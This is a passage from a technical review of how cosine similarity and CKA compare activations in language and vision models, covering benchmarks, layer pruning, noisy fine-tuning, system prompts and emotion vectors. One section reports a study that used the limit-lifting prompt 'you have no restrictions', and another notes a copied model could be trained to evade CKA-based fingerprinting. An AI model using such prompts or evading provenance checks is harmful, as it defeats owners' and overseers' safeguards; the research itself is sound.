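| French, harmless | (-10, -1) | (-10, 1) | 0.98 | no | yes |

The retrained model gets every French request wrong, and its unit 2 is uncorrelated with the original model's unit 2. Yet the average cosine is 0.99, linear CKA is 0.9999, and Gaussian CKA stays above 0.999 at every bandwidth. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation lowers both the average cosine and linear CKA to 0.5. Centring has no effect, because both units already average zero.

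CKA is the more extreme of the two, because a unit with 100 times the variance of another counts 10,000 times as much.

### Extreme units in language models

Real models have units like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine between random pairs of tokens into the contribution of each unit. They then removed the units that contributed most and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original cosines:

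| Model and layer | Share of average cosine from one unit | Variance explained without that unit | Variance explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In GPT-2, the top unit makes up most of the average cosine but has little effect on which pairs score higher than others. A large, nearly constant unit has this effect, and centring corrects it. In BERT, a single unit also determines which pairs look similar, and centring isn't enough because that unit varies a lot between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising every unit, which brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

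They also set single units to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The units that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. However, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces extreme units in the last layer of many newer language models to a heuristic of predicting frequent words, so removing such units before a comparison also removes something the model uses.

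Extreme activations have a similar effect on CKA. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000. In models with such large activations, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while other models needed hundreds. If one component explains half the variance and 500 others share the rest equally, the first has 99.8% of the weight in linear CKA. The score between two such layers is then close to the squared correlation between their largest components, regardless of the other 500.

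Some researchers now correct for dominant directions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a model's activations on clean and altered prompts, drops the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. This is a rough correction, since five may be too many or too few, and a dominant direction spread over many units would remain.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging measures by how well they track behaviour. A measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough to ignore changes that don't.

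For sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to judge the sentiment of sentences. Its accuracy was 80% with all components, and guessing would give 50%. They counted a deletion as detected once it changed the layer by more than a new set of random starting weights would:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then |
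|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

They summarise this as CKA failing to detect changes outside the top ten principal components, but in this layer the number is closer to 23 (3% of 768).

PWCCA, a variant of CCA, failed the specificity test. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another BERT than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better because under CKA the two layer 7s were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network.

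A broader comparison tested whether networks that a measure rates as further apart also differ more in behaviour. The table gives some of the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would be perfect:

| What varied | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Sentiment classifier | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Sentiment classifier | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
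| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading inference questions | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on antonym questions | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

CKA was the best of the three measures for differences in depth and the worst for deleted components, so its weakness is limited to small directions. No measure did well in the last row. The third row also complicates the idea of specificity, because the fine-tuned models differed only in their random seed, but their accuracy on the misleading questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A measure that ignored the seed would have missed a real difference.

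Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes distance because it was the most consistent. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains why it differs from CKA. The singular values sᵢ of the covariance between two layers measure how strongly the layers share each direction. CKA adds up sᵢ², while Procrustes adds up sᵢ. The two layers described earlier share only one component, which has nine times the variance of the other, and their CKA is 0.988 while their Procrustes similarity is 0.9. But Procrustes can also miss differences, as it gives 0.99 for the two refusal models.

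### Moving CKA without changing behaviour

A few extreme examples can distort CKA as much as a few extreme units. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, start with a centred layer X and make a copy in which some of the examples move together in one direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

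(ρ / (1 - ρ)) × (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D,

where ρ is the share of examples that stay in place, m is their mean, and D is the layer's effective number of dimensions.

Moving one example has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, so for a single outlier ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 examples, a D of 100 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the mean, the limit of CKA is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 examples have not changed. CKA gets close to this limit only when the outlier is very far away, and is still around 0.7 when the outlier is at about 32 times the typical distance. In some language models, the first token of a text can be that far from the mean.

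Davari and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the representations of all images in one class away from the others, CKA fell quickly towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and the altered representations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of one image also brought CKA towards zero, but at much greater distances.

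They then trained the network to reach chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised CKA between all pairs of layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers look like a Christmas tree, with an accuracy of 85.5%. Gaussian CKA was almost as easy to manipulate, with accuracies of 85.4% and 84.3%. They found that the network had raised its scores by pushing part of one class far away from everything else, much as the theorem suggests.

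This shows that CKA can be high or low regardless of a model's accuracy. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such cases, and Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA in general. The result matters most when somebody has a reason to manipulate the score. *REEF*, for example, uses CKA to identify language models derived from a protected one, and someone who copied the protected model could in principle train the copy to lower its CKA with the original.

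### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Networks can also score as similar because they process the same data. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between the networks was high in the early layers, although the filters in those layers looked completely different.

Cui and colleagues attribute this kind of similarity to the inputs. Their correction, described earlier, removes the part that is predictable from the raw images. Corrected CKA still matched layers between networks with different starting weights, and it tracked accuracy on unfamiliar data better than ordinary CKA did.

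### The ReSi benchmark

The early criticisms each covered a handful of measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Six tests each define what a good measure should detect:

- differences in accuracy between two models
- differences in their individual predictions
- whether they learned from correct or random labels
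- whether they rely on a shortcut planted in the training data
- how much the training data had been altered to make the model more robust
- how far apart two layers of the same network are

The ranks below combine all six tests, with 1 as the best of 24:

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Aligned cosine | 13 | 3 | 4 |
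| Second-order cosine | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |

Aligned cosine rotates one layer to fit the other, then averages the cosine across examples. Second-order cosine takes each example's similarities to its nearest neighbours and compares them between the two layers. ReSi did not include the ordinary sample-wise cosine, so its results are not evidence for or against using that measure within one model.

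No measure was best on every test. CKA came first overall in language, but for BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, it scored only 0.59 out of 1 at separating correct from random labels, while aligned cosine scored 0.99. CKA also had almost no correlation with differences in accuracy (-0.06).

Distance correlation was the most consistent measure in the table. It is the normalised form of distance covariance, which makes it the square root of CKA with the distance-based kernel described earlier. Like linear CKA, it is based on normalised HSIC, but its kernel is characteristic. It uses distances where linear CKA in effect uses squared distances, so the dominant directions have less influence. That may be why it did better outside language, though the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

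Except in the layer comparison, the tests used only the last hidden layer of classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.7 billion parameters. The rankings may not hold for the middle layers of a large chat model.

Agreement between measures can also depend on which models a study includes. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes ranked 27 representations in much the same order. Without the artificial controls, agreement on the remaining 16 fell markedly, and CKA changed the order of the trained models most. Much of the overall agreement had come from the easy task of separating trained models from controls.

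### Similar outputs from different representations

All these benchmarks assume that similar behaviour should go with similar representations, but theory gives only limited support for this. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that either kind of similarity can occur without the other. Representations can vary less when a network has to keep working despite noise in its weights, because it must then use representations specific to the task. Similar representations may therefore reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared function.

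Nielsen and colleagues studied models that end in a softmax, including language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. CKA can still be below 1 because it is not invariant to all invertible linear maps.

This guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. In the proof, each input's activation lies near the vector of its correct label. A second model arranges the labels in a different order, so different labels are neighbours. Lengthening all the label vectors then pushes the probability of the top label towards 1 in both models, which makes their outputs converge without changing the activations. In a simulation, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability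 distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew from length 3 to 18. The average canonical correlation between the two sets of activations never exceeded 0.001.

The theorem requires more labels than dimensions. Language models meet this condition, with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions, but an ordinary ten-class image classifier does not. Nielsen and colleagues therefore used networks with only two dimensions in the final layer for their CIFAR-10 experiment. In one training run, "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the average canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not close. The experiment shows that models with similar losses can have different representations,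 but it does not show that this happens when their probabilities are nearly identical.

They also define a stricter distance between output distributions, which accounts for unlikely labels as well as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00012. But in small synthetic tasks, wider networks had more similar output distributions and representations than narrower ones, so large models may be more alike than the bound guarantees.

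### Fourteen language models

The opposite case, similar representations with different behaviour, is the subject of Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and computed linear CKA between every pair of models at the last token of the prompt:

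| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Cases where two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Cases where two models gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

The "decision" is the first layer at which a linear classifier can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode their inputs similarly but reason differently.

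The evidence for the first part of the table is weaker than it looks. The CKA scores use the biased formula, and the hard group had only 201 problems. With that many problems, two unrelated layers of 2,048 units with equal variance in all directions would score 0.91 by chance. The true chance level is probably lower, but without it we can't tell how much similarity there is to explain. Whether hard problems score higher also depends on the subject. The difference was clear in science and truthfulness, negligible in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

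The drop to 0.274 is the most striking result, but it is hard to reconcile with the same paper's average of 0.917 for deep layers. A low CKA in late layers need not mean different reasoning, because those layers also prepare the next token and these models have different vocabularies. The study did not compare the steps the models took to reach their answers.

Pairs of models that disagreed had CKA scores at least as high as pairs that agreed, so a high score did not indicate a shared answer. Untrained models also scored higher than trained ones. A CKA of 0.87 between two language models is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they have learned the same thing.

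However, CKA is sometimes related to behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found consistent trends between the CKA of two models and how they behaved when interacting, using linear, Gaussian and debiased versions of CKA.

### What a geometric score can support

One defence of CKA is that it describes geometry, and nobody should have expected it to test function. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) accept this point, writing that CKA, RSA and Procrustes "were never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence".

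Their own experiment supports this. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a penalty that made individual units specialise in single digits. Average CKA with the baseline was 0.976 with or without the penalty, although the units responded very differently. This is expected because CKA is invariant to rotation, and a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones without moving the examples relative to each other. The penalty had a small effect on behaviour. Average accuracy on heavily blurred images fell from 31.8% to 28.2%, and the difference was not significant at any single level of blur.

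Deleting a representation's small components barely changes the distances between examples, so CKA is correct to stay high when they are removed, despite the complaint that it overlooks them. A high score can still support the claim that two layers arrange a given set of inputs in a similar pattern, provided it is well above chance and doesn't depend on a few outliers. It doesn't establish the stronger claims that researchers often attach to it, such as that two networks use the same mechanism, will fail on the same inputs, or learned their similarity from the data. Nor does a low score establish that two networks behave differently.

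One claim about function does survive in a limited form. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a target z, with one value per example, that we want to read from each layer with a weighted sum of units. If the only penalty is on large weights, the best readout from centred activations X is proportional to XXᵀz, and the agreement between the readouts from X and Y is proportional to

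zᵀ XXᵀ YYᵀ z.

Linear CKA is exactly the normalised average agreement between such readouts over random, uncorrelated targets. A high CKA therefore means that the readouts agree on average over all possible tasks. This average gives more weight to targets that follow the directions of largest variance, because those targets produce the largest readouts.

For the two refusal models, the readout for language is 100 times as large as the readout for refusal, so language determines the average. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could fix the target z in advance. If z is 1 for harmful requests and -1 for harmless ones, the two models' agreement is exactly 0, although their CKA is 0.9999.

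## Language-model studies that apply both measures

When two sets of activations share coordinates, researchers can compute both the sample-wise cosine and CKA. Two layers of one residual stream share coordinates, and a model usually keeps its coordinates through fine-tuning. Each combination of high and low scores then has a likely explanation:

| Cosine | CKA | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
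| High | High | The vectors have hardly moved, at least along their largest components |
| Low | Low | The arrangement of the examples has changed |
| Low | High | All the vectors have rotated or changed sign, or (if the cosine is uncentred) shifted together |
| High | Low | A large shared mean hides the differences (if the cosine is uncentred), or a few very long vectors have changed |

Within one model, later layers still use the old directions after a layer's activations are rotated or shifted, so the model's behaviour can change greatly even when CKA is 1.

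Very long vectors can make the two scores differ greatly even after centring. Suppose 10,000 examples have vectors of length 1 spread evenly over 100 dimensions, except for one vector that is 100 times as long. Shrinking that vector to length 1, without changing its direction or any other vector, gives an average centred cosine above 0.999 between the old and new vectors, but a linear CKA of only about 0.1.

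None of the four combinations determines whether the model's output changes. The two refusal models from the previous section scored high on both measures, but for every French request, one refused and the other did not. If retraining had instead reversed the language unit for harmless requests, the average cosine would be 0.01 and CKA 0.0001, but the two models would refuse the same requests.

### Removing a layer

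One way to shrink a language model is to remove the layers that change their input least. Researchers often score each layer as 1 minus the cosine between the vectors that enter and leave it, averaged over tokens and texts. They don't centre the vectors first. A layer with a score near 0 is supposedly unnecessary.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that this can fail completely. For any set of labelled examples and any small ε, they construct a transformer that classifies every example correctly. Its lowest-scoring layer has a score of ε, and without that layer the model gets every example wrong. A small version has two classes and five units. For an example of class A, the activations are:

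| Stage | Activations |
|---|---|
| Input | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| After block 1 | (0, 0, 10, 1, 0) |
| After block 2 | (1, 0, 10, 1, 0) |
| After block 3 | (10, 1, 0, 1, 0) |

For class B, the values of units 1 and 2 are swapped, as are those of units 4 and 5. The model answers A if unit 1 is larger than unit 2 and B if it is smaller, and the other units do not affect the answer. Block 2 copies the class into units 1 and 2. Block 3 amplifies the values in those units and adds 1 to the wrong one. Without block 2, block 3 has nothing to amplify but still adds 1 to the wrong unit, so an example of class A ends as (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and the model answers B.

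The pruning comparison in the paper doesn't include CKA, but we can work out how it would do on this example, with equal numbers of A and B:

| Block | 1 - cosine | 1 - centred cosine | 1 - CKA | Accuracy without the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.29 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0 | 100% |

Uncentred cosine ranks the only necessary block last, because the constant 10 in unit 3 outweighs the change that block makes. Centring removes the constant and puts the block first. Under CKA, all three blocks score 0, as if they did nothing. This always happens with two classes, because there are only two different vectors to compare. Block 2 would score 0 even with more classes, because it adds a second copy of information already in the activations, which only doubles the centred Gram matrix.

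Centring wouldn't help if unit 3 were just as large and irrelevant but varied between examples. Both measures compare a layer's input with its output, and neither accounts for how later layers transform a small change.

Hinostroza and colleagues then tested the 28 middle layers of three language models on ten datasets. For four of the datasets, the cosine scores came from 256 sequences per dataset, each as long as the model's context window. If high-scoring layers matter most, the correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy after removing it should be strongly negative. It was -0.46 in Pythia, -0.23 in Mistral and -0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo has a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average.

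Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine misjudged a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem because they ranked the 28 layers and counted every rank except the exact one as an error, so random guessing would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Excluding small errors lowers it to 53.6%. Even that is hard to interpret, since layers with nearly equal effects on accuracy have no reliable order, so the weak correlations are better evidence.

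Their alternative is to remove each layer in turn and measure the drop in accuracy. They used both methods to remove a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, with calibration data drawn from all eight benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.0% with the accuracy-based method and to 60.1% with cosine. The accuracy-based method took 4.6 hours on average, while cosine took under nine minutes. It was also more sensitive to the calibration data, reaching only 50.2% with web text alone, while cosine stayed near 60% regardless of the data. So cosine is a poor guide to what a particular layer does, but it is a reasonable, fast default for pruning.

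### Grouping similar layers

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, use both measures to halve the number of layers in 13 language models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters:

1. They run 512 texts of 128 tokens each through the model and average each text's token vectors at every layer.
2. From these averages, they compute the similarity of every pair of layers, with either cosine or linear CKA.
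3. They sort the layers into groups of similar ones, with half as many groups as layers.
4. In each group, they keep the layer that changes its input most, according to the cosine score from the previous subsection.
5. They fine-tune the smaller model briefly.

Both measures use the same 512 vectors, but only CKA centres them. All the texts have the same length, so the effect of length on mean-pooled vectors can't explain any difference between the two measures' results.

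The method groups layers by cosine similarity unless the groups are too uneven. It switches to CKA if one group contains more than 40% of the layers, or if an entropy measure of how evenly the layers are spread across groups falls below 0.70. The rule uses only the calibration texts, not the test results. The method used CKA for four models, in which the largest cosine group contained 46 to 58% of the layers. In the other nine models, the largest group contained at most 22%.

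The main test was perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower values mean better predictions. The baseline, ShortGPT, removes the layers with the lowest cosine scores. Grouping gave a lower perplexity than ShortGPT on 12 of the 13 models, and the difference was significant on ten. For Qwen2.5-7B, grouping gave a perplexity of 26.7, compared with 44.9 for ShortGPT and 6.7 for the full model, so the smaller model still predicted text much worse than the original.

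Neither measure was better for every model. In the four models with uneven groups, perplexity averaged 25.3 higher with cosine than with CKA. In the other nine, it was 9.3 higher with CKA. In a separate single-run test on Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity was 35.0 with cosine, 42.5 with ShortGPT and 48.9 with CKA.

Usama and Jung suggest that cosine does better because it keeps information about individual texts. A simpler explanation is that cosine compares layers in their shared coordinates. The layer they keep has to replace the rest of its group, and later layers depend on fixed directions in their input. CKA would group a layer with a rotated copy of itself, even though the copy could not replace it. But without centring, a large shared mean could give many layers high cosine similarity and produce one oversized group. Running the method with centred cosine would show whether the switch to CKA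 is necessary.

The method for choosing which layer to keep in each group could matter far more than the similarity measure. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its group gave a perplexity of 450, compared with 35 for keeping the layer that changed its input most.

Some of the published figures don't fit the method. SmolLM3-3B has 36 layers, which the method should divide into 18 groups. A group with 58% of the layers would contain 21, leaving 15 layers for the other 17 groups. Another table lists six groups for Qwen2.5-7B, but the method requires 14. Either some groups were empty or the figures are wrong, so it is unclear exactly what the switching rule measured.

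The paper's motivating claim is that, among layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8, non-adjacent pairs outnumber adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times. But there are far more non-adjacent pairs to begin with. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the 27 adjacent pairs pass the threshold, compared with 125 of the 351 non-adjacent pairs (36%). With 512 texts and 3,584 units, the worst-case chance level is 0.875, so some of those pairs may pass by chance.

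Mistral-7B was the one clear failure, with a perplexity of 32.2 compared with 28.4 for ShortGPT. Applying CKA to separate token vectors from 128 texts lowered it to 29.9, but this changed both the measure and the pooling, so it is unclear which change mattered. Usama and Jung attribute the failure to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend. In the original Mistral-7B, that window covers 4,096 tokens, so it can't have excluded anything in texts of 128 tokens. They also found that 5% of positions accounted for 68% of the variance across positions. The enormous activation of a first token could produce this pattern.

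### Comparing trees of tokens

In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) argue that cosine misses how the tokens within a layer relate to each other, because it compares layers one token position at a time. They build a tree for each layer by linking each token to the earlier token whose vector is closest, then compare the trees.

CKA already addresses part of this objection, but it gives most weight to the largest distances, while a tree records only which earlier token is nearest to each token. One of their measures counts the edits needed to turn one layer's tree into another's. This count does not change under rotation, shifts or uniform scaling, and a few extreme vectors would affect it much less than they affect CKA.

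Cos-Struct, another of their measures, is closer to ordinary cosine. It scales each token vector to length 1, averages each token with its branches, working up to the first token, and takes the cosine between the resulting vectors of two layers. It therefore still requires shared coordinates, and its definition includes no centring. The averaging also weights tokens very unequally. If the tree is a simple chain, the first token has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, so the score mostly reflects the first few tokens.

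In a pilot study, Sakajo and colleagues found that measures based on the trees improved layer pruning in some settings. As with cosine, this tests whether the trees are useful for pruning, not whether they describe the model's computation.

### Fine-tuning on noisy data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The paper trains one copy of each model on clean data and others on data in which 20 to 40% of the examples have wrong answers, typing errors or grammatical errors. It then uses centred cosine and linear CKA to compare the clean and noisy copies at every layer, on the same 1,000 test examples per task. The comparison between the two measures is unusually fair because both are applied to the same data with the mean removed.

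Of the types of noise tested, wrong labels reduced accuracy most. With 40% of the labels wrong, Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, while typing errors in the same share of examples left it at 94.2%. Both similarity measures were high in the early layers and generally lower in later ones, and wrong labels lowered them most. The paper plots the cosine similarities without listing their values, but it reports CKA values of 0.11 to 0.42 under noise, compared with at least 0.89 between clean models trained with different random seeds.

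A low cosine similarity alone could mean that the noisy model had rotated its activations without changing the examples' positions relative to one another. CKA would then have stayed near 1. CKA also fell, so rotation can't be the whole explanation.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on sentiment, one direction that separates positive from negative reviews may account for much of the variance in the last layers. If so, wrong labels would weaken that direction, and CKA would fall sharply even if most other directions stayed the same.

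Examples whose predicted answers changed usually had lower similarity than the rest. In Qwen2's final layer, with 40% of sentiment labels wrong, CKA was 0.26 for the changed examples and 0.61 for the unchanged ones. For Llama-2 on question answering, similarity was slightly higher for the changed examples. These comparisons link similarity to behaviour, but the paper reports no interventions on the activations to test whether the differences cause the errors.

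Training on noisy data was also unstable. Three more runs of Llama-2 with 40% wrong sentiment labels had accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The comparison between clean models doesn't show how much two noisy runs would differ. The third run did worse than guessing, so it may have learned to swap the labels. If it did so by reversing the sentiment direction, centred cosine could turn negative while CKA stayed high.

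### Changing the system prompt

A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the user's message, such as "answer as a Shakespearean actor". In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared activations with and without such prompts in 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 20 system prompts and 100 user queries. They computed centred linear CKA over each query's tokens, then averaged the scores over the queries.

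They counted a layer as affected if its average CKA with the no-prompt version was below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, the shares of affected layers were:

| Type of prompt | Layers affected |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

They also computed cosine similarity on the same activations, after joining all the token vectors into one long vector. The correlation between cosine and CKA was 0.03, while the correlation between CKA and Procrustes distance was 0.99. They treat cosine as a negative control and expected it to miss the relations between tokens.

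The lack of correlation is more surprising than they suggest. Both versions come from the same model, so the rotation that best aligns them should usually be small, and centred cosine would then give similar results to Procrustes. They don't mention centring when they describe their cosine measure. If they didn't centre, the cosine may mostly reflect an offset that the prompt adds to every token, or a few very large activations.

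An offset would also change the paper's main conclusion. A simple classifier identified the type of prompt from the change in activations, with an average accuracy of 97.8% across layers, yet CKA stayed near 1 for safety prompts. Usama and Chang infer that the model registers a safety prompt without acting on it deeply. But adding the same vector to every token of a query leaves centred CKA at exactly 1, and such a vector can have a strong effect. Researchers add vectors in this way to steer models towards or away from refusal. A high CKA therefore can't distinguish a safety prompt with little effect from one that acts through such an offset.

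They also found that safety prompts and the instruction "you have no restrictions" changed CKA in nearly the same pattern across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the two use near-identical pathways. This doesn't follow either, because CKA has no sign, so small changes in opposite directions lower it by about the same amount. One could test whether the prompts push the model in the same direction by subtracting the no-prompt activations from the activations with each prompt, then taking the cosine between the two differences.

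Some affected layers may also have gone uncounted when queries were short, because with 20 tokens and 4,096 units, even unrelated layers can have a CKA above the 0.95 threshold.

The study includes a causal check. On ten coding queries per model, Usama and Chang replaced the activations of the five lowest-CKA layers with their no-prompt versions and measured how much of the output still looked like code. They then did the same for the five highest-CKA layers. Replacing the low-CKA activations had the larger effect in 16 of 17 models. In the three largest models, the measure changed by more than 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

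This check shows that CKA can locate layers where a prompt matters, but the result partly follows from the method, because replacing activations that differ a lot is a bigger intervention than replacing similar ones. The check also used coding tasks, so it doesn't show whether safety prompts work through small changes or through shifts.

### Emotion vectors across layers

Earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, found directions that represent emotions, and adding them to the activations changed the model's behaviour. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for similar directions in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote 1,539 stories, nine for each of 171 emotions. At every layer, van der Ben and colleagues averaged the activations for each emotion and removed the main directions of variation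 found in 40 neutral texts, which gave one vector per emotion.

Linear CKA compared the arrangement of all 171 vectors between layers, while cosine similarity compared a single derived vector, the valence direction, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. This direction was generally the first principal component, provided that component correlated significantly with human ratings of pleasantness. Both comparisons were based on the same stories.

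In Gemma, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers. But on the stories written by Apertus, the correlation between Gemma's first component and the ratings peaked at 0.79 in layer 13 and fell almost to zero by layer 18. Gemma's valence direction also changed from layer to layer. Even on the stories written by Gemma, which gave cleaner results, the cosine between the valence directions of neighbouring layers was at most about 0.55 in magnitude. In Apertus, on its own stories, the cosine between the valence directions of any two layers was at most 0.49 in magnitude, and CKA fell as low as 0.33.

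van der Ben and colleagues conclude that Gemma preserves information about valence but doesn't encode it along a consistent axis. The high CKA is weaker support than it seems. With only 171 vectors and a few thousand units, the worst-case chance level is above 0.9. CKA could also stay high if a model lost valence but kept larger differences between emotions.

The axis may appear unstable because the study used the first principal component to find it. Suppose the emotions vary along two perpendicular axes, valence and something else, with variances of 1.1 and 1.0. In the next layer the variances are 1.0 and 1.1, and nothing else has changed. The first principal component switches from valence to the other axis, so its correlation with the ratings drops from 1 to 0, and the cosine between the two first components is 0. Linear CKA is 0.995. This reproduces the pattern in Gemma, although valence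 lies along the same direction in both layers.

The small cosines between neighbouring layers also suggest an estimation problem. Each block adds to the existing residual stream, so a direction that carried valence in one layer would normally still carry some of it in the next. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a cosine of -0.55 between two components need not mean that valence has reversed.

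A better test of whether the layers share a usable valence axis would be to fit a valence direction directly to the ratings in one layer and check whether it predicts the ratings of other emotions in the next. Steering the model along that direction would show whether later layers use it, but van der Ben and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.
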